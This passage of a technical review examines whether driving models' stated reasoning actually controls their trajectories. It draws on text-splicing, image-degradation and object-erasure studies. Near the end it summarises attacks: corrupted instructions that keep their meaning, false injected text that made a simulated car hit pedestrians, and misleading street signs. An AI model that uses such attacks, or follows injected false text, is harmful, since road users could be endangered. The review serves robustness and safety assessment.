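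Foutter and colleagues found signs that Alpamayo's trajectories can improve without better stated reasoning. They compared its outputs on 200 recorded samples before and after reinforcement learning. An annotator judged whether the two reasoning texts differed in substance and whether each one fitted the scene. The model often produced the better trajectory after reinforcement learning even when its text was no better, or was worse. The pattern was weak and varied between groups, but better text can't account for all of the improvement in trajectories.

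Song and colleagues also measured a model's attention, the weights it gives to earlier tokens. While the model wrote the trajectory, its final layer gave 27% of its attention to the text inputs, 19% to the reasoning and under 2% to the images. They describe reasoning and planning as almost entirely disconnected, but 19% is a substantial share, and in the middle layers the reasoning received more attention than the text inputs (21% against 18%). Attention is also weak evidence, because a model can attend to a word that makes no difference to its output.

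Their last test is more informative because it changes the input to a finished model. They mirrored the sideways part of the car's recent path, so that a car that had merged from the left seemed to have merged from the right. The model's planned manoeuvre reversed too. In many cases the text still gave correct reasons for a left turn while the trajectory turned right, so the false history outweighed the text. (A model that passed this test might still ignore its reasoning, because a planner that used only the cameras would pass as well.)

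### Editing the model's own text

Manalu and colleagues worked with finished models and edited their reasoning. They first let the model write its text, then changed the text and made the model plan from the new version, with the same images, ego history and random seed. They used five edits:

| Edit | What happens to the text |
|---|---|
| Deletion | It disappears |
| Filler | Meaningless characters of the same length replace it |
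| Swap | A decision from another scene replaces the decision |
| Mistake | A language model rewrites the decision so that it is wrong, such as "nudge right" for "nudge left" |
| Negation | A fixed template states the opposite of the decision |

A model might react to any change in wording, even one that leaves the meaning alone. To allow for this, the researchers also gave each model a harmless paraphrase of its own text and subtracted the effect:

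effect of edit = D(path after edit, original path) − D(path after paraphrase, original path)

D is the displacement between two trajectories from the same model, so it measures how far the path moved, not how good the path is. Suppose a model wrote "slow down for the cyclist". If replacing this with "speed up, the road is clear" moves its path by an average of 0.9 metres, and paraphrasing it as "reduce speed because of the cyclist" moves it by an average of 0.3 metres, the effect is 0.6 metres. The effect is negative when the paraphrase moves the path further than the edit does.

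These are the average effects in metres, with the effect of blanking the cameras for comparison:

| Model and recordings | Deletion | Filler | Swap | Mistake | Negation | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 0.450 | 0.393 | 0.012 | 0.196 | 0.016 | 2.37 |
| ORION, DriveLM | 0.178 | 0.194 | 0.022 | −0.018 | 0.107 | 2.41 |
| AutoVLA, NVIDIA's recordings | 0.667 | 0.440 | 0.112 | 0.261 | 0.037 | 2.58 |
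| Alpamayo 1, NVIDIA's recordings | 0.219 | 0.027 | 0.070 | 0.483 | 0.101 | 3.24 |
| Alpamayo 1.5, NVIDIA's recordings | 0.005 | 0.098 | 0.475 | 0.639 | 0.600 | 3.28 |

AutoVLA and ORION reacted most when the reasoning text was missing or meaningless. That doesn't show that they use its meaning, since missing reasoning is unfamiliar input and could disturb the plan for that reason alone. If they used the meaning, the mistake and the negation should have had similar effects, because both state a wrong decision. But for AutoVLA on DriveLM, the mistake had twelve times the effect of the negation. AutoVLA's path ended on the stated side in 93% of scenes, but this agreement is poor evidence that the path depends on the reasoning.

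Alpamayo 1.5 is the only model that responded clearly to all three changes of meaning. Deleting its reasoning text had barely more effect than paraphrasing it. The model can apparently plan about as well without any reasoning, but false reasoning still changes its path. An assessor who only deleted the text would have missed this effect.

For the mistake, the effect on Alpamayo 1.5 relative to blanking the cameras is

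0.639 / 3.28 ≈ 0.19,

or about 19%. Manalu and colleagues call the link between reasoning and action weak largely because of this ratio. But the comparison is severe, because a model with no images has lost nearly everything it knows about the road. A false sentence could have a fifth of that effect and still matter.

It helps to convert the distances into braking. A car that brakes harder by b metres per second squared falls behind its original path by ½bt² after t seconds. The mistake moved the end of Alpamayo 1.5's 6.4-second path by an average of 2.09 metres, which gives

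b = 2 × 2.09 / 6.4² ≈ 0.10 m/s².

Few passengers would notice a change that small, but the figure is an average over 349 recorded events. An average of two metres could come from small changes in every event or from a few events in which the path moved by twenty metres. It also combines changes in speed with changes in direction. To make a safety decision, an assessor needs to know the effect in each event, including whether the car sped up when the false text called for it.

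NVIDIA's two Alpamayo models differ in their backbone as well as in reinforcement learning, so the stronger and more consistent response of version 1.5 could come from either change. Manalu and colleagues treat reinforcement learning as the only difference.

### Removing the object named in the text

Manalu and colleagues tested whether the models' text was a response to the scene, which editing the text doesn't reveal. They erased the object that each model had given as its reason, using an image-editing model that also removes shadows and reflections, because the red glow of a tail light could reveal an erased car. They discarded edits that left traces, then reran each model on the altered images to get new text and a new planned path. The test covered 157 objects for Alpamayo 1.5, 164 for Alpamayo 1 and 104 for AutoVLA.

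In these tests, the new text never treated the erased object as still present, which is encouraging because it shows that the text depends on the images. But the new trajectory did not always match the manoeuvre in the new text. In the scene where Alpamayo 1.5's text switched from nudging right to nudging left, the path stayed roughly the same.

Even when the text and the path both change, the text may not have caused the change in the path. Erasing a pedestrian changes the images, and the planner receives the images directly. To separate the two influences, an assessor can combine each version of the images with each version of the text. Suppose a car approaches a crossing at 8 m/s, and these are its planned speeds after three seconds:

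| | Text: "stop for the pedestrian" | Text: "the crossing is clear" |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian in the images | 2 m/s | 3 m/s |
| Pedestrian erased | 7 m/s | 8 m/s |

An ordinary object-removal test would compare only the 2 m/s and 8 m/s results and find a difference of 6 m/s. The full table shows that the images account for 5 m/s of that difference and the text for 1 m/s.

Mayumu and colleagues propose a classification that has the same weakness. They alter the images and record which outputs change. If both the text and the trajectory change, they call the response faithful. If only the trajectory changes, they call it a silent failure, because someone reading the text gets no warning. The silent-failure label is useful to anyone who plans to monitor a car through its text. But a model whose text had no influence on its trajectory would still be labeled faithful if both changed with the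 images. The text also has to change more than it does between repeated runs on the same images, and Alpamayo 1's text usually varies between such runs.

### Splicing in new text

In their study of ORION and Alpamayo, Nguyen and colleagues wrote replacement text in each model's usual format and spliced it in before the model planned its path. To check that splicing alone didn't change the path, they first ran a control they call a selfsplice, in which they put the model's own text back through the same procedure. The path stayed the same, apart from differences of under two millimetres in ORION.

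The main test used an empty simulated city street with a green light. ORION was told that a pedestrian or an animal was blocking the lane, or that the light was red. In each case it planned a path about 0.2 metres longer over three seconds, meaning it sped up slightly. With the false pedestrian text in place for the whole drive, the car's average speed rose from 6.45 to 8.17 m/s. The only hand-written text that made it brake more often than usual was an instruction to accelerate.

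The researchers then took some text that ORION had written itself at a moment when it braked, and inserted it at every step of another run. This shortened the path in 81.9% of the plans, by an average of 0.437 metres over all of them. Oddly, the text described a clear road and recommended maintaining speed. So they tried two versions that kept the words but not the meaning:

| Text given to ORION | Share of plans that got shorter | Average change over 3 s |
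|---|---|---|
| Its own text from a moment when it braked | 81.9% | −0.437 m |
| The same words in random order | 81.4% | −0.429 m |
| The word "depicts", repeated to the same length | 90.4% | −0.846 m |

The repeated word had nearly twice the effect of the real text. The effect also depended on the number of repetitions, with three in each answer making the path slightly longer and 150 shortening it by 3.7 metres.

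ORION's trajectory therefore reacts to its text, but hardly to what the text means. If an assessor had only replaced the reasoning and checked for a change in the path, ORION would have passed. A better test uses several versions of the text for each scene, all of similar length:

| Inserted text | If the path depends on the meaning | If it depends only on the wording |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own text | No change | No change |
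| The same meaning in other words | Little change | Often a change |
| The opposite meaning | A change in the direction the text implies | A change in any direction |
| The original words in random order | The original text's influence mostly disappears | The original text's influence may remain |

Alpamayo 1.5 behaved very differently on the same street. When Nguyen and colleagues inserted a false reason to stop, its planned path over two seconds became shorter, by an average of 0.346 metres for a nonexistent pedestrian and 0.391 metres for a nonexistent stopped car. When they inserted a reason to accelerate, the path became longer by an average of 0.083 metres. The path changed in the same directions on a second route.

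The effect built up when the car actually drove. With the false stopped car in its text at every step, it was 2.1 metres behind an undisturbed run after two seconds, 10.2 after four and 20.1 after 5.9. The false pedestrian cost it 14.9 metres over the same 5.9 seconds. To fall 20.1 metres behind, a car would have to brake steadily at

2 × 20.1 / 5.9² ≈ 1.2 m/s²,

while the single plans imply only about 0.2 m/s². Each new plan starts from the lower speed that the last one produced. The ego history also shows a car that is already slowing, which probably encourages the model to slow further.

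The clearest case was on the empty suburban road, where Alpamayo 1.5 generated text describing nonexistent speed bumps and animals and never finished the route. When the researchers replaced that text with a reason to accelerate, the model finished every time. The road and images came from the same simulation, so the false text was at least part of what had been stopping it.

Alpamayo 1 responded in the same directions, but the false reasons to stop had one-eighth to one-sixth as much effect. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the difference to reinforcement learning but note that the newer model also has a stronger backbone and more training data.

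They treat the sizes of these effects as upper bounds because CARLA's images are unfamiliar to Alpamayo, which may give the text more influence. They expect the effects to go in the same direction on real images. The caveat about size doesn't apply to ORION's results.

### Questions about causes

An assessor can also ask the model directly what matters in a scene. *CausalDriveBench* sorts the visible objects in 850 recorded city scenes into three groups. A green light is active if the car is moving because of it. A pedestrian waiting beside the crossing is dormant, because she doesn't affect the car yet but would if she stepped out. A parked vehicle that can't affect the car's path is a distractor.

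They formally define an object as active if the car's speed, acceleration or heading would have been different had the object been absent for the past two seconds. A language model drafted the labels, and people corrected 46% of them. The team then generated 7,285 questions from the corrected labels. Some are about what is affecting the car now, and others are about what would happen, or would have happened, under different conditions. A check of 365 questions found errors in under 1%.

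The best of 13 models, the general-purpose Cosmos-Reason2, answered 70.6% correctly. Five-sixths of the questions had two possible answers and the rest had four, so guessing would score

0.833 × 50% + 0.167 × 25% ≈ 45.8%.

Alpamayo 1.5 scored 36.9%, far below the general model used as its parent for comparison. The scoring counted unreadable answers as wrong, so a model can score below chance without getting causes backwards. ORION got 68.7% of the two-option questions right but none of the four-option ones, apparently because its answers to those were unreadable.

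Across the 13 models, question-answering accuracy had almost no correlation with trajectory error (about −0.1), so a model's answers are a poor guide to how well it plans. But this comparison between models can't show whether changing one model's text would change the path it plans.

The benchmark tests that more directly with 1,000 questions that describe a change to the scene, such as a pedestrian stepping into the road, and ask for a new trajectory while the images stay the same. Alpamayo 1.5's path changed appropriately in 16.8% of cases and stayed essentially the same in 34.0%. ORION's path stayed essentially the same in 98.7%. The best driving model, WiseAD, responded appropriately in 48.7%.

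These rates are hard to apply to a car on the road. The question contradicts the camera images, and a controller may be right to follow the images over a hypothetical sentence. The published prompts also require Alpamayo 1.5 to write its waypoints as text, but it normally plans with a separate action expert, so its poor answers may reveal little about that network.

### Hiding the inputs

The same team also hid different inputs from four models in one scene, where the car was accelerating through a green light. They replaced each model's reasoning with five incompatible versions: a pedestrian is approaching, the light has turned red, accelerate, turn left, turn right. If the trajectory depended on the reasoning, the five trajectories should have diverged.

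With camera images available, none of the four models produced paths that visibly fanned out in response to the text. OpenREAD, another driving model, began to respond to the text when the researchers hid the images, and responded more when they also hid the ego history. It seems able to use the text but to rely on it only when it has little other input. Two general-purpose models produced unusable paths without images, so the test was uninformative for them.

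Alpamayo 1.5 showed no response in any combination. Removing its reasoning altogether also left its path essentially unchanged as long as it had the images and history, which is consistent with the edits by Manalu and colleagues, where deletion had almost no effect. But the lack of response in every combination conflicts with the results of their other edits and of the splicing experiments.

### How one model can be "strongly causal" and "decorative"

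Some of the disagreement comes from the range of models. "Weakly coupled" is a verdict on four models together, including ORION and AutoVLA, whose paths responded little to changes of meaning. For Alpamayo 1.5 alone, the three studies differ in these ways:

| | Nguyen and colleagues | Manalu and colleagues | *CausalDriveBench* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description | Strongly causal | Weakly coupled | Decorative |
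| Scenes for the text test | Empty simulated roads | 349 recorded real events | One recorded real scene |
| Change to the text | A false reason to stop or accelerate | A different or opposite decision | Five incompatible instructions |
| Comparison | The path with the model's own text | The change when the cameras are blank | Whether the plotted paths visibly spread |

The first two studies' results are closer than their descriptions suggest. In the simulator, a false reason to stop affected a single Alpamayo 1.5 plan about as much as extra braking of 0.2 m/s². On real recordings, the mistaken decision had an effect equivalent to about 0.1 m/s². These conversions are rough because the edits on real recordings also changed directions and the researchers subtracted the effect of a paraphrase. But the effects are similar in size, and Nguyen and colleagues expected a somewhat smaller effect on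 real images.

Nguyen and colleagues call the effect strong partly because it was consistent. The average change was under 0.4 metres, but its ratio to the usual variation was about 1, which is large by statistical convention. The 20-metre gap came from repeating the false text for almost six seconds. Manalu and colleagues changed one plan at a time and compared the result with total loss of visual input, which makes nearly any effect look small.

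The masking result is harder to reconcile, because Alpamayo 1.5 still didn't respond to the new text when there were no images or history to compete with it. Extra braking of 0.1 to 0.2 m/s² would be difficult to see on a plot, since it shortens a path by less than a metre over three seconds, but that can't easily explain the lack of response under masking. The scene may have been unusual, or the new text may not have reached the planner properly. A self-splice would check whether the insertion itself changes the path, and a case in which the text is known to move the path would check whether the text reaches the planner.

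The two larger sets of experiments are better evidence than a single scene. Alpamayo 1.5's trajectory probably depends on the meaning of its text, though much less than on its images. A false sentence does more damage the longer it persists. ORION's trajectory depends on its text mainly in ways unrelated to meaning. These conclusions may not hold for a student model trained on Alpamayo's outputs.

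### Defining faithfulness

Mayumu and colleagues start from a sensible definition, in which text is faithful to the degree that it represents the factors that caused the trajectory. They then propose a mathematical version. With R for the reasoning, T for the trajectory and X for the input, a perfectly faithful model should satisfy

I(R; T | X) ≈ 0.

The left side is the conditional mutual information. It measures how much the text reveals about the trajectory to someone who already knows the input:

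I(R; T | X) = H(T | X) − H(T | X, R),

where H is uncertainty, measured in bits. A fifty-fifty choice between two paths has an uncertainty of one bit. Mayumu and colleagues want the difference to be close to zero because faithful text should come from the scene and should not be a justification of the path.

But text with no influence on the car can also produce a zero. Suppose a car approaches an amber light and can either stop or go:

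| Behaviour in this scene | Uncertainty about the path | Uncertainty after reading the text | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes "stop" or "go" at random, and the text determines the path | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Writes "stop" or "go" at random, and chooses the path separately at random | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Writes "stop" or "go" at random, and always stops | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
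| Always writes "stop", and the text makes it stop | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |

The model in the first row fails under this definition even though its text controls the car. The second and third rows pass, although their text has no effect on the driving. The definition also can't distinguish the third row from the fourth, where the text does cause the stop. Any model that always produces the same path for the same input will score zero, whether or not its text affects the path.

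Requiring a high value instead wouldn't solve the problem, because the text and the path could share a source of randomness inside the model and vary together even if neither affected the other. The formula describes what an observer can learn from the outputs, but testing for causation requires knowing what happens to the path when someone changes the text.

Foutter and colleagues build such a change into their definition. In a perfectly faithful model, the images lead to a description, the description to a justification, the justification to a named manoeuvre and the manoeuvre to a trajectory. Each step depends only on the one before it. For the last step, their condition amounts to

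p(trajectory | do(manoeuvre = "turn right"), images) = p(trajectory | manoeuvre = "turn right").

The word "do" means that someone has overwritten the manoeuvre instead of letting the model choose it. If the assessor changes "keep lane" to "turn right", the car must plan a right turn, whatever the images show.

This definition correctly rejects text that has no effect on the action, but it's too strict to use as the standard for passing. In Alpamayo, AutoVLA and ORION, the planner also receives information from the images, so the text is never its only input. Removing that information would usually be unsafe, because "turn right" doesn't specify the position of the kerb or the distance to a cyclist, and the planner would have to guess them.

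For a safety decision, it is more useful to measure how much the stated reasoning changes the planned path, and whether the path changes in the direction the reasoning describes. Both can vary between scenes, so a single faithfulness score will hide the cases that matter most.

### When false text overrides the cameras

Nguyen and colleagues looked for such cases by putting a real obstacle in the simulated road and giving Alpamayo 1.5 false text at every step. The text told it to accelerate because the road ahead was clear. They ran each version four times:

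| Obstacle | With the model's own text | With the false text |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian near the kerb | Stopped every time | Hit the pedestrian in 4 of 4 runs |
| Pedestrian in the middle of the lane | Stopped every time | Hit the pedestrian in 3 of 4 runs |
| Stopped car filling the lane | Stopped every time | Stopped every time |

These results suggest that the text can override the images when an obstacle is hard to see but not when it fills the view. This pattern is plausible, but the sample is tiny. Using 95% confidence intervals, four crashes in four runs are compatible with a true crash rate as low as 40%, and no crashes in four runs are compatible with a rate as high as 60%. The runs also repeated the same few simulated scenes.

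The researchers also chose the false sentence and kept it in place throughout. On the road, the model would have to make the mistake itself and repeat it for long enough to matter. It is more likely to describe the road as clear when the pedestrian is partly hidden or badly lit than when she is easy to see. The images would also do least to correct the mistake in those conditions.

Nguyen and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between faithfulness and robustness. In Alpamayo 1.5, the text can help explain the driving because it influences it, but a false sentence can then cause a crash or an unnecessary stop. ORION's output can include a false statement that a nearby red light is green without affecting how the car drives. For the same reason, when ORION stops at the light, an investigator can't use its text to find out why.

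## Testing with degraded and hostile inputs

Car cameras get dirty, face low sun and operate in fog, and a model is more likely to write something false about the road when the images are unclear. An assessor can easily test for this by degrading recorded images in software and comparing the model's outputs before and after. The comparison is harder to interpret, because Alpamayo's outputs also vary when the images are unchanged.

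### Damaging the images

Most kinds of damage are a simple calculation on the brightness of each pixel, which runs from 0 (black) to 255 (white). Suppose a pedestrian's coat has a brightness of 60 and the road behind her has a brightness of 120:

| Damage | Calculation | Coat | Road | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 60 | 120 | 60 |
| Darkness | Multiply by 0.4 | 24 | 48 | 24 |
| Overexposure | Multiply by 1.6 | 96 | 192 | 96 |
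| Dense fog | Mix 30% of the image with 70% white | 197 | 215 | 18 |
| Heavy sensor noise | Add a random amount to each pixel (standard deviation 70) | About 60 | About 120 | 60, but smaller than the noise |

Overexposure makes this pedestrian easier to see, but it turns everything brighter than 159 pure white, which could hide a pale van against the sky.

In *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, Mammen, Mammen and colleagues (2026) describe how to simulate other kinds of image degradation. For glare, they add a bright spot at a random place. For motion blur, they average each pixel with its neighbours along a row of 15 to 34 pixels, and for a dirty lens, they heavily blur two to four oval patches. They choose the severity at random for each image, which gives a fair average. Alpamayo 1.5's accuracy on one set of questions fell from 50% to between 44% and 47%.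 To find the point at which a model fails, an assessor needs fixed severity levels instead.

These recipes are only approximations. Their fog formula leaves out distance, so it hides a nearby pedestrian as much as a distant lorry. Dirt on a real lens also stays in the same place from one frame to the next.

### Reading the four outcomes

After the damage, the stated reasoning may change or stay the same, and so may the trajectory. None of the four combinations is always good or always bad:

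| Reasoning | Trajectory | Harmless explanation | Dangerous explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes | Changes | The model reports poor visibility and slows down | The model no longer detects a hazard and drives on |
| Same | Changes | The car slows a little and the same reason still applies | The car drives differently and the text gives no warning |
| Changes | Same | The model words the same reason differently | The text is now false, and something else determines the path |
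| Same | Same | Everything important is still visible | The model wasn't using the cameras |

The right outcome depends on what the damage hid. Neither output should change much if thin haze leaves the car ahead clearly visible, but both should change if dense fog hides it. The assessor therefore has to judge, for each image, whether the damage removed anything relevant to the driving decision, ideally before seeing the model's answer.

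The last row is the easiest to mistake for success. In *RoboDriveVLM*, a robustness benchmark by Liao, Qi and colleagues (2025), moderate fog raised one model's average path error only from 0.39 to 0.41 metres. That model may cope well with fog, or it may plan mostly from the car's recent motion, which fog doesn't affect.

### Fog, noise and darkness

*Lost in Fog* (Priyadershi and Frtunikj, 2026) is the largest test of this kind on a driving model with stated reasoning. The two NVIDIA employees ran the released Alpamayo 1 weights on 1,996 recorded clips, once with clean images and once with each of eight kinds of damage, for about 18,000 runs. They counted the reasoning as changed if even one word differed.

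With clean images, the trajectory missed the human driver's path by 2.00 metres on average. The damage had these effects:

| Damage | Added error | Reasoning changed | Trajectory moved more than "5 m" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light fog | 0.06 m | 16.9% | 18.1% |
| Noise, level 10 | 0.01 m | 18.1% | 18.8% |
| Overexposure | 0.06 m | 31.9% | 34.7% |
| Dense fog | 0.09 m | 33.8% | 47.3% |
| Noise, level 30 | 0.07 m | 35.0% | 48.5% |
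| Darkness | 0.05 m | 39.0% | 51.7% |
| Noise, level 50 | 0.15 m | 45.4% | 61.0% |
| Noise, level 70 | 0.30 m | 52.7% | 70.6% |

In one clip, the model first wrote that it was keeping its distance from the vehicle ahead. With heavy noise in the images, it wrote, without expressing doubt, that it would keep to its lane because nothing needed attention. Priyadershi and Frtunikj found that the model's statements were generally just as confident with damaged images as with clean ones.

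Their main finding is that the trajectory moved by 21.8 metres on average when the reasoning changed and by 4.1 metres when it didn't. These distances are easy to misread. The researchers took the gap between the clean and damaged trajectories at each of the 64 waypoints and combined the gaps as

deviation = √(d₁² + d₂² + … + d₆₄²).

If the trajectories are exactly 1 metre apart at every waypoint, the deviation is √64 = 8 metres. Dividing the reported deviations by eight gives a typical gap of about 2.7 metres when the reasoning changed and 0.5 metres when it didn't. The other results support this reading, because the clean and damaged trajectories each missed the human driver's path by about 2 metres. They can't have been more than about 4 metres apart on average, but the mean deviation over all runs was 10.2 metres.

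Priyadershi and Frtunikj treat a deviation above 5 metres as unsafe and describe it as enough to carry a car across several lanes at motorway speed. By their formula, braking about 0.07 m/s² harder than before could produce a 5-metre deviation, even though the car would be 1.4 metres short of its original endpoint after 6.4 seconds.

A trajectory that moves also isn't necessarily worse. The heaviest noise pushed 70.6% of trajectories past the threshold but added only 0.30 metres to the average error, so many must have moved closer to the human driver's path or stayed about as far from it. The error is an imperfect measure because the human drove in the original conditions, so a model that sensibly slows down for fog has a higher error.

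The error grew by roughly 0.05 metres for every increase of 10 in the noise level, which the researchers offer as a rule of thumb for developers. The rule is based on four noise levels, and the last step (from 50 to 70) added more than twice as much error as the first (from 10 to 30), so it would probably underestimate the error at levels above 70.

The increase in error also varied by situation. It was largest when the car had to obey a signal (up to 0.36 metres) or follow another vehicle (up to 0.34 metres). Priyadershi and Frtunikj report that following had the lowest error on clean inputs, at 1.75 metres, and conclude that the model is most fragile where it normally does best. But their follow-up on the same clips, *When and How Severely* (2026), lists lower clean errors for keeping to a lane (1.31 metres) and passing (1.54 metres).

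### Why 0.99 means less than 0.53

*Lost in Fog* reports a correlation of 0.99 between how often the reasoning changed and how far the trajectory moved on average, with one data point for each of the eight kinds of damage. Across the 15,968 individual pairs of clean and damaged runs, the correlation between changes in reasoning and movement of the trajectory is 0.53.

The first is almost bound to be high, because worse images disturb both outputs more. It would be high even if the two changes never happened together. Imagine a test with 100 clips at each level of damage:

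| Damage | Clips with changed reasoning | Clips with a moved trajectory | Clips with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Moderate | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Severe | 50 | 50 | 0 |

The correlation across the three rows is 1, but treating changed reasoning as a warning about a particular clip would be wrong every time.

The second correlation, 0.53, is the one needed to judge a single drive. Squaring it shows that whether the reasoning changed accounts for about 28% of the variation in how far the trajectory moved. This moderate link weakens as the images get worse, from 0.64 in light fog to 0.38 with the heaviest noise, so the text is least informative in the conditions where a warning would matter most.

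### What a text-only monitor would miss

Mayumu and colleagues tested the same Alpamayo 1 weights on a different kind of degraded input. They blurred the front camera's images and covered 10% of their area. The trajectory changed in 259 of 265 usable runs, and in 38 of those the reasoning stayed the same.

The equivalent counts for *Lost in Fog* follow from its published alarm statistics, if "changed" means that the trajectory moved past the 5-metre threshold:

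| Outcome | Blur and covering | *Lost in Fog* |
|---|---|---|
| Both changed | 221 (83.4%) | 4,529 (28.4%) |
| Only the trajectory changed | 38 (14.3%) | 2,471 (15.5%) |
| Only the reasoning changed | 5 (1.9%) | 914 (5.7%) |
| Neither changed | 1 (0.4%) | 8,054 (50.4%) |
| Total | 265 | 15,968 |

A monitor that watched only for changes in the text would have missed 38 of the 259 changed trajectories in the first test, or

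38 / 259 ≈ 14.7%.

In *Lost in Fog* it would have missed 2,471 of 7,000, or 35.3%.

In the first test, the reasoning changed in 85% of the runs where the trajectory changed, but also in five of the six where it didn't, so the lower figure doesn't make the text a better warning there. Because the reasoning changed in nearly every run, a change did little to show which trajectories had changed, though six runs are too few to measure the false-alarm rate properly. In *Lost in Fog*, the reasoning changed in 65% of the runs where the trajectory moved past the threshold and in only 10% of the others, so a change did help identify the affected runs.

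Both calculations assume the monitor can compare each output with the output for a clean image. A car on a foggy road has no clean image of the scene, so any monitor built on these signals would need a substitute.

### How much of the change is chance

Alpamayo 1 gave different reasons on 88 of 100 clips when only the random seed changed. The seed sets the random numbers the model uses to choose its words and start its trajectory. If the clean and blurred runs used different seeds, some of the 221 cases in which both outputs changed would have changed even without the blur.

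The 88% isn't directly comparable with the test on blurred images, because it counts any difference among three runs, while the blur test compares two. If two of the three texts match, two of the three possible pairs differ. If all three texts are different, all three pairs differ. The share of pairs that differ by chance must therefore lie between

88% × ⅔ ≈ 59% and 88%.

With blurred images, the reasoning changed in 226 of 265 runs, or 85%. If the seeds differed, the blur may have accounted for as much as 26 of those 85 percentage points, or for none of them.

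Mayumu and colleagues used seeds 42, 43 and 44 for the clean runs but don't state which they used for the blurred ones. Judging by the numbers, they probably didn't match the seeds. *Lost in Fog* did match them, and even its heaviest noise changed the reasoning in only 52.7% of clips, so the much larger effect of a modest blur is odd. The covered patch might explain some of the gap if it often hid the vehicle named in the text.

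The count of 259 changed trajectories has a similar problem, because Mayumu and colleagues don't give the distance that counted as a change. They sampled two trajectories for each set of blurred images, and the average spread they report implies that the two were about 1.4 to 2 metres apart. A threshold well below that would count ordinary randomness as an effect of the blur.

Priyadershi and Frtunikj reset the random seed to 42 before every clean and every damaged run, and kept the temperature, which controls how often the model picks a less likely word, at 0.6. They conclude that random variation can't have contributed to the changes they measured.

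That conclusion is a little too strong. Suppose the model gives "keep distance" a 52% chance with clean images and 50% with faint noise. If the random number falls between those values, the noise changes the sentence, though with most other seeds it would not. The model also draws the random numbers for the trajectory after writing the text. If the new text is a word longer, the trajectory may start from different random numbers, unless the researchers reset the seed between the two stages. The trajectory would then tend to move whenever the text changed, even if the damage to the images had no other effect. Since two trajectories for the same images can be 1.4 to 2 metres apart, this might explain a good part of the 2.7-metre gap.

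The paper's results also differ where perfectly repeatable runs would match. In a separate experiment, the researchers cut the model off after one token so that it planned without reasoning, which raised its error under every condition. They also listed the error with reasoning for comparison, and at noise level 30 it was 1.97 metres, compared with 2.07 in the main results. They may have used a different set of clips, but the 0.10-metre gap is larger than the effect of six of the eight kinds of damage.

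Choosing the most likely word every time wouldn't necessarily fix this. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains that language-model services can give different answers to the same request even at a temperature of zero. It would also test a different set-up from the one people use, because NVIDIA's example code for the newer Alpamayo 2 Super sets the temperature to 0.6 as well.

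These studies need the same control as the blank-image tests, which is a set of repeated runs on the original images. For each clip, the assessor runs the clean images with several seeds and the damaged images with the same seeds, setting the seed separately for the text and the trajectory. Then

effect of damage = share of clean–damaged pairs that differ − share of clean–clean pairs that differ.

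The share of clean–damaged pairs that differ and the share of clean–clean pairs that differ should both come from pairs with different seeds. If the shares are 85% and 70%, the damage accounts for 15 percentage points. The same subtraction works for the distance between trajectories. Pairs with matched seeds are a second check, because they show which clips change even when the random numbers start out the same.

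Chance may also explain why image filters seemed to help on some clips and hurt on others. Priyadershi and Frtunikj tried six standard filters for cleaning up damaged images, and the best reduced the average deviation of about 22 metres by only 0.7 metres, which wasn't statistically significant. The filters seemed to reduce the deviation by 9.8 metres where it had been above 30 metres and increase it by 7.9 metres where it had been below 10. The researchers therefore suggest using filters only on badly degraded images. But clips with unusually large deviations will mostly deviate less when rerun, with or without a filter, and clips with unusually small deviations will mostly deviate more. The researchers would need to rerun the same clips without a filter to separate the filters' effect from chance.

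### Deliberate attacks

An attacker can look for the inputs that do the most harm, so a model that copes with ordinary fog may still be easy to manipulate. The work on hidden states showed that altered images can send the car towards another road user without changing any of the model's text.

*ReasonBreak* (Teymoorianfard, Petit and colleagues, 2026) corrupted the written instructions that Alpamayo receives while preserving their meaning, and left the images unchanged. Such errors can also happen by accident, for example when a car's speech recognition gets a spoken request wrong. The paper's summary gives attack success rates of up to 89% against the reasoning and 72% against the trajectory, but the two figures come from different tests.

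The 89% is for Alpamayo 1 on 195 recorded scenes. An attack succeeded if any of up to 100 attempts changed the meaning of one part of the reasoning, such as how the car ahead related to the driver's own. Each attempt was compared with a single clean run, so ordinary variation between runs could count as success too. If a harmless rerun had even a 2.2% chance of changing the meaning, the chance of at least one change in 100 attempts would be

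1 − 0.978¹⁰⁰ ≈ 89%.

The real attacks succeeded much sooner, after about seven attempts on average, so a uniform 2.2% rate can't be the whole explanation. Some scenes may have produced unstable reasoning from the start. An assessor would test this by repeating the clean instructions 100 times and counting the "successes".

The 72% comes from closed-loop simulation of 50 clips, with one corrupted instruction at each step and no search for the best one. Here success meant that the car strayed at least half a metre further from the recorded path than in a clean run, for several steps in a row. The threshold matters a great deal:

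| Extra distance from the recorded path | Alpamayo 1 | Alpamayo 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m | 72% | 48% |
| 1 m | 58% | 34% |
| 2 m | 44% | 26% |
| 3 m | 32% | 20% |

A half-metre deviation may be harmless on an empty road but serious beside a cyclist. In the simulator, successful attacks on Alpamayo 1 led to about three or four more collisions.

On the recorded scenes, successful attacks on Alpamayo 1's reasoning were associated with slightly fewer predicted collisions, while attacks that moved its trajectory raised the collision rate from about 10% to 16%. Attacks on Alpamayo 1.5 succeeded less often, but those that changed its reasoning were more likely to make its driving worse. This fits the earlier evidence that text influences the path more in Alpamayo 1.5 than in Alpamayo 1.

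Clearly written instructions with a harmful meaning had almost no effect on either output. Teymoorianfard and colleagues also built a simple defence that restores the instructions to a standard form before the model receives them. It cut the attack success rate against Alpamayo 1's reasoning as a whole from 83.6% to 42.8%. They acknowledge that it wouldn't stop an attacker who adapted to it or altered the images.

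### Misleading signs

Text in the street is harder to defend against, because a car has to obey some of it. A sign that reads "turn right" may direct traffic around a closed road, or someone may have put it up to send cars the wrong way.

In *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!*, Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026) tested seven general-purpose models with both helpful and misleading text in their images. The models could usually read the text but often ignored it when they planned what to do. Models with better spatial perception were more likely to follow the text, but they followed misleading text more readily than helpful safety warnings. Six existing defences reduced the harm but had the serious drawback of making the models ignore useful warnings too.

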